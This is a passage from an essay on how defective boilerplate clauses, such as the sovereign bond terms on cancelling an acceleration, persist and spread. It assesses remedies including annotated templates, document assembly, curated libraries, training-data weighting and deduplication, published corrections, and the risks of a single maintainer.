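At an IMF conference in January 2003, Randal Quarles, a US Treasury official and former partner at a New York law firm, explained to the lawyers that American company bonds require every holder's consent partly because a bankruptcy court can deal with holdouts when a company fails. Countries have no bankruptcy court, so that reason doesn't apply to their bonds. The explanation reassured some of the lawyers, and Mexico issued its bonds the next month. It was one influence among many, but it suggests that knowing a clause's history can make people more willing to change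 it.

A template could keep that history next to the clause, along with a named maintainer and a list of earlier versions. For the power to cancel an acceleration, the note might read: "Lets a majority stop a few holders from disrupting restructuring talks. Must work while the state is unable to pay." A drafter who read this would be much more likely to notice that the deposit condition defeats the clause. The version history would also show whether somebody added the condition on purpose. This is a proposal, but it would take little effort and would help drafters catch errors that they cannot find by comparing the contract with others.

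The maintainer's experience matters too. Most sovereign debt lawyers handle both new bonds and restructurings, but Lee Buchheit worked almost entirely on restructurings and had argued for measures against holdouts since 1991. He was instrumental in designing Uruguay's 2003 clauses, which pooled votes across bonds and went well beyond Mexico's. Lawyers who saw the clauses mainly as an answer to official pressure preferred to change as little as possible. Despite Buchheit's experience, the deposit condition was in Uruguay's bonds by 2006. Someone who knows how clauses perform in disputes will notice more than a lawyer who works only on new bonds, but can still overlook a condition that hasn't yet caused a dispute.

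West (2024) proposes a law school course on encrusted boilerplate. The course would teach more lawyers to notice these problems, but it would not give their clients any more reason to pay to fix them.

### Document assembly and maintained libraries

Ken Adams has long argued that lawyers should generate contracts with document-assembly software. The user answers a questionnaire, and the software builds the contract from text that experts have already written. In *What to Use for Drafting Contracts* (Adams on Contract Drafting, 2025), he compares this with copying old contracts and with asking a language model. Copying limits the drafter to the choices in the old contract. A model needs dozens of instructions for a long contract, and its output is unfamiliar, so the lawyer has to check it from scratch.

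Document assembly could help meet all three conditions for a repair. The questionnaire makes the user consider choices that copying would hide, the provider has a commercial reason to keep the text sound, and a correction reaches every contract generated afterwards. But Adams sells such templates and offers no test of whether they contain fewer errors.

The main difficulty with document assembly is the work it takes. *For Creating Contracts, Document Assembly Is the Clear Winner Over Generative AI*, a post on Adams on Contract Drafting, mentions that a user of Adams's confidentiality questionnaire may have to answer 70 or more questions. The post concedes that document assembly has been "a notorious underachiever", because few people have the expertise to build good templates and most organisations are too small for the work to be worthwhile. In April 2025 Adams's new library had only three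 templates: a confidentiality agreement, a service agreement and a set of boilerplate clauses.

Adams's objection that a user would have to think of every instruction has weakened as models have improved. A model can now prompt the user with questions, explain the options and insert the answers, while the template supplies the legal text. Models might also make templates easier to build by drafting the questionnaire for an expert to correct. The expert would still have to decide what each clause should do.

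A firm that prefers retrieval can get some of the same benefits from a maintained library, but only if the software treats approved text differently from old deals. If 86% of all bonds contain the faulty condition on cancelling an acceleration, and a search returns five earlier bonds at random, all five will contain the condition in 47% of searches. Adding one corrected template to a library of several hundred deals barely changes this figure. The firm has to make the software use the approved clause first, or mark the old versions as faulty so that the model doesn't follow them.

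The firm should also record when a lawyer departs from the approved clause. If ten lawyers make the same change in a month, either the template has a problem or the lawyers are repeating a mistake. The maintainer can use the record to ask them why they made the change, which would be impossible with only the signed contracts.

### Why deleting a bad phrase can backfire

Developers could also try to correct errors in the text that models learn from. However, deleting every document that contains a known bad phrase would also delete the articles that expose the mistake, as Snoswell and colleagues warn about "vegetative electron microscopy". Those articles have to quote the phrase to explain why it is nonsense, and a simple search cannot distinguish them from articles that use it by mistake.

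Deleting warnings about an error matters because they may be the only text from which a model can learn that it is an error. If 1,000 contracts contain a defective clause and 20 articles criticise it, a keyword filter deletes all 1,020 documents. A model trained on what remains is less likely to write the clause unprompted, but if a lawyer gives it an old contract that contains the clause, it may miss the defect because nothing in its training data explained it. The filter also discards everything else in those contracts.

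Marking the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is better than deleting it. Snoswell and colleagues report that the Problematic Paper Screener, a tool that searches scientific papers for suspicious wording, now flags the phrase. A reader can then check whether a paper uses it or merely discusses it. Developers could similarly keep documents that contain the phrase but train the model to treat it as an error.

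### Labels, duplicates and corrected text

Labelling AI-written text helps mainly with errors that models introduce. If a developer knows which contracts a model drafted, it can leave them out of the training data or check them more carefully. But lawyers and models edit each other's drafts, so a label saying that AI helped with a contract may soon apply to nearly all contracts. A more useful label would identify the template and version behind each clause. If somebody later found a mistake in that version, the label would show which contracts had inherited it.

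A dated collection of human-written contracts would help researchers detect phrases that have recently spread. If a phrase never appears in 1,000 contracts signed before 2022, its true share at that time was very probably below 0.3%. If it appears in 20 of 1,000 newer contracts, it has clearly spread, and somebody should find out why. Researchers could assemble such a collection now because the SEC's public archive records filing dates. The collection would not reveal old errors, and a new phrase might have come from a change in the law instead of a language model.

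The effect of removing duplicates from training text depends on what counts as a duplicate. A filter that removes only identical documents would keep the clauses shared by two contracts with different names and amounts. A filter that removes duplicate clauses could reduce a common error but make a rare one more common. The table compares this second filter with giving extra weight to sound clauses. It assumes that the training text contains 100 bonds with the errors at their known frequencies, and that the sound and faulty versions of each clause each have four different wordings.

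| Treatment of the training text | Share of faulty cancellation clauses | Share of over-broad cross-default clauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 11% |
| Keep one copy of each wording | 50% | 50% |
| Count each sound clause ten times | 38% | 1% |

Removing the duplicates discards the information that 89 bonds had the proper cross-default definition and only 11 lacked it. Repetition helps a model when most drafters are right. A developer would ideally remove duplicates only where the common version is wrong, but that requires knowing which version is wrong.

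Giving sound clauses extra weight has the same requirement. It works for both errors in this example, though the sound cancellation clause has to count more than six times to outweigh the faulty one. The developer should weight the clause rather than the whole contract, because a bond with a sound cancellation clause may have several other flaws, and counting the whole document ten times would reinforce those too.

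All these methods require someone to publish what is wrong and what should replace it. These corrections now tend to appear in law review articles, conference talks and blog posts. A machine-usable correction would contain the faulty wording, its replacement, the reason for the change, and the kinds of contract and governing law the change applies to. Developers could use such corrections to weight training text, law firms could use them to search their libraries, and models could use them to check drafts.

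GPT-4o found far more of the void clauses in German employment contracts when it had lawyers' short rules to consult, which is some evidence that published corrections would help a model check contracts. The test supplied the rules while the model was working, so it doesn't show that training on published corrections would have the same effect. But it suggests that a short, explicit correction is worth publishing even if developers never retrain a model on it. Publishing a correction also makes it easier for firms to depart from the old text, since they can all cite the same reason for doing so.

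Snoswell and colleagues want AI companies to disclose more about their training data. Outsiders can test whether a model still repeats an error, but without this disclosure they can't tell whether the developer has corrected the source. Common Crawl alone holds millions of gigabytes, so few researchers outside large companies could search it.

### How much control should one maintainer have?

Many of these remedies give more control to whoever maintains the shared text. Some markets are already quite centralised. In the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's sample, 83 of 141 small and mid-sized banks used a version of the same provider's checking account form. One revision by that provider could fix a clause, or introduce a mistake, for more than half of the sample.

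Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance per year of introducing an error into a clause. If they keep separate forms, about one firm will make the mistake each year. If they share one form whose maintainer is equally careful, no firm will get a new error in 99 years out of 100, but all 100 will get it in the remaining year. The average number of new errors is the same, but the shared form is more dangerous if a single ruling could upset a whole market, as the pari passu ruling threatened to do.

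A shared form also gives more people a chance to notice the mistake. If each of the 100 firms has an independent 2% chance of spotting it in its next deal, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. But this helps only if that firm reports the problem and the maintainer acts on it. Each firm's chance may also be much lower than 2%, because lawyers tend to trust a form that everyone else uses.

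I would therefore centralise the record of known errors more readily than the drafting. Firms can all use the same list of corrections while keeping their own templates, and each firm's reviewer still has a chance to catch a wrong entry before the firm adopts it. Where a shared template or model makes sense, the maintainer could try a new version in a few deals before releasing it to everyone, and publish the changes so that outsiders can object.

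Even a perfect template does not change existing contracts. Three years after Mexico's issue, almost every new bond under New York law had a collective action clause, but about 40% of all outstanding international bonds still had none. A state can offer to exchange its old bonds for new ones. Uruguay did this in 2003, and holders of more than 90% of the debt accepted. But Uruguay was close to default and needed to restructure its debt anyway. A state that is paying its debts on time has little reason to bear the expense of an exchange just to correct a clause.
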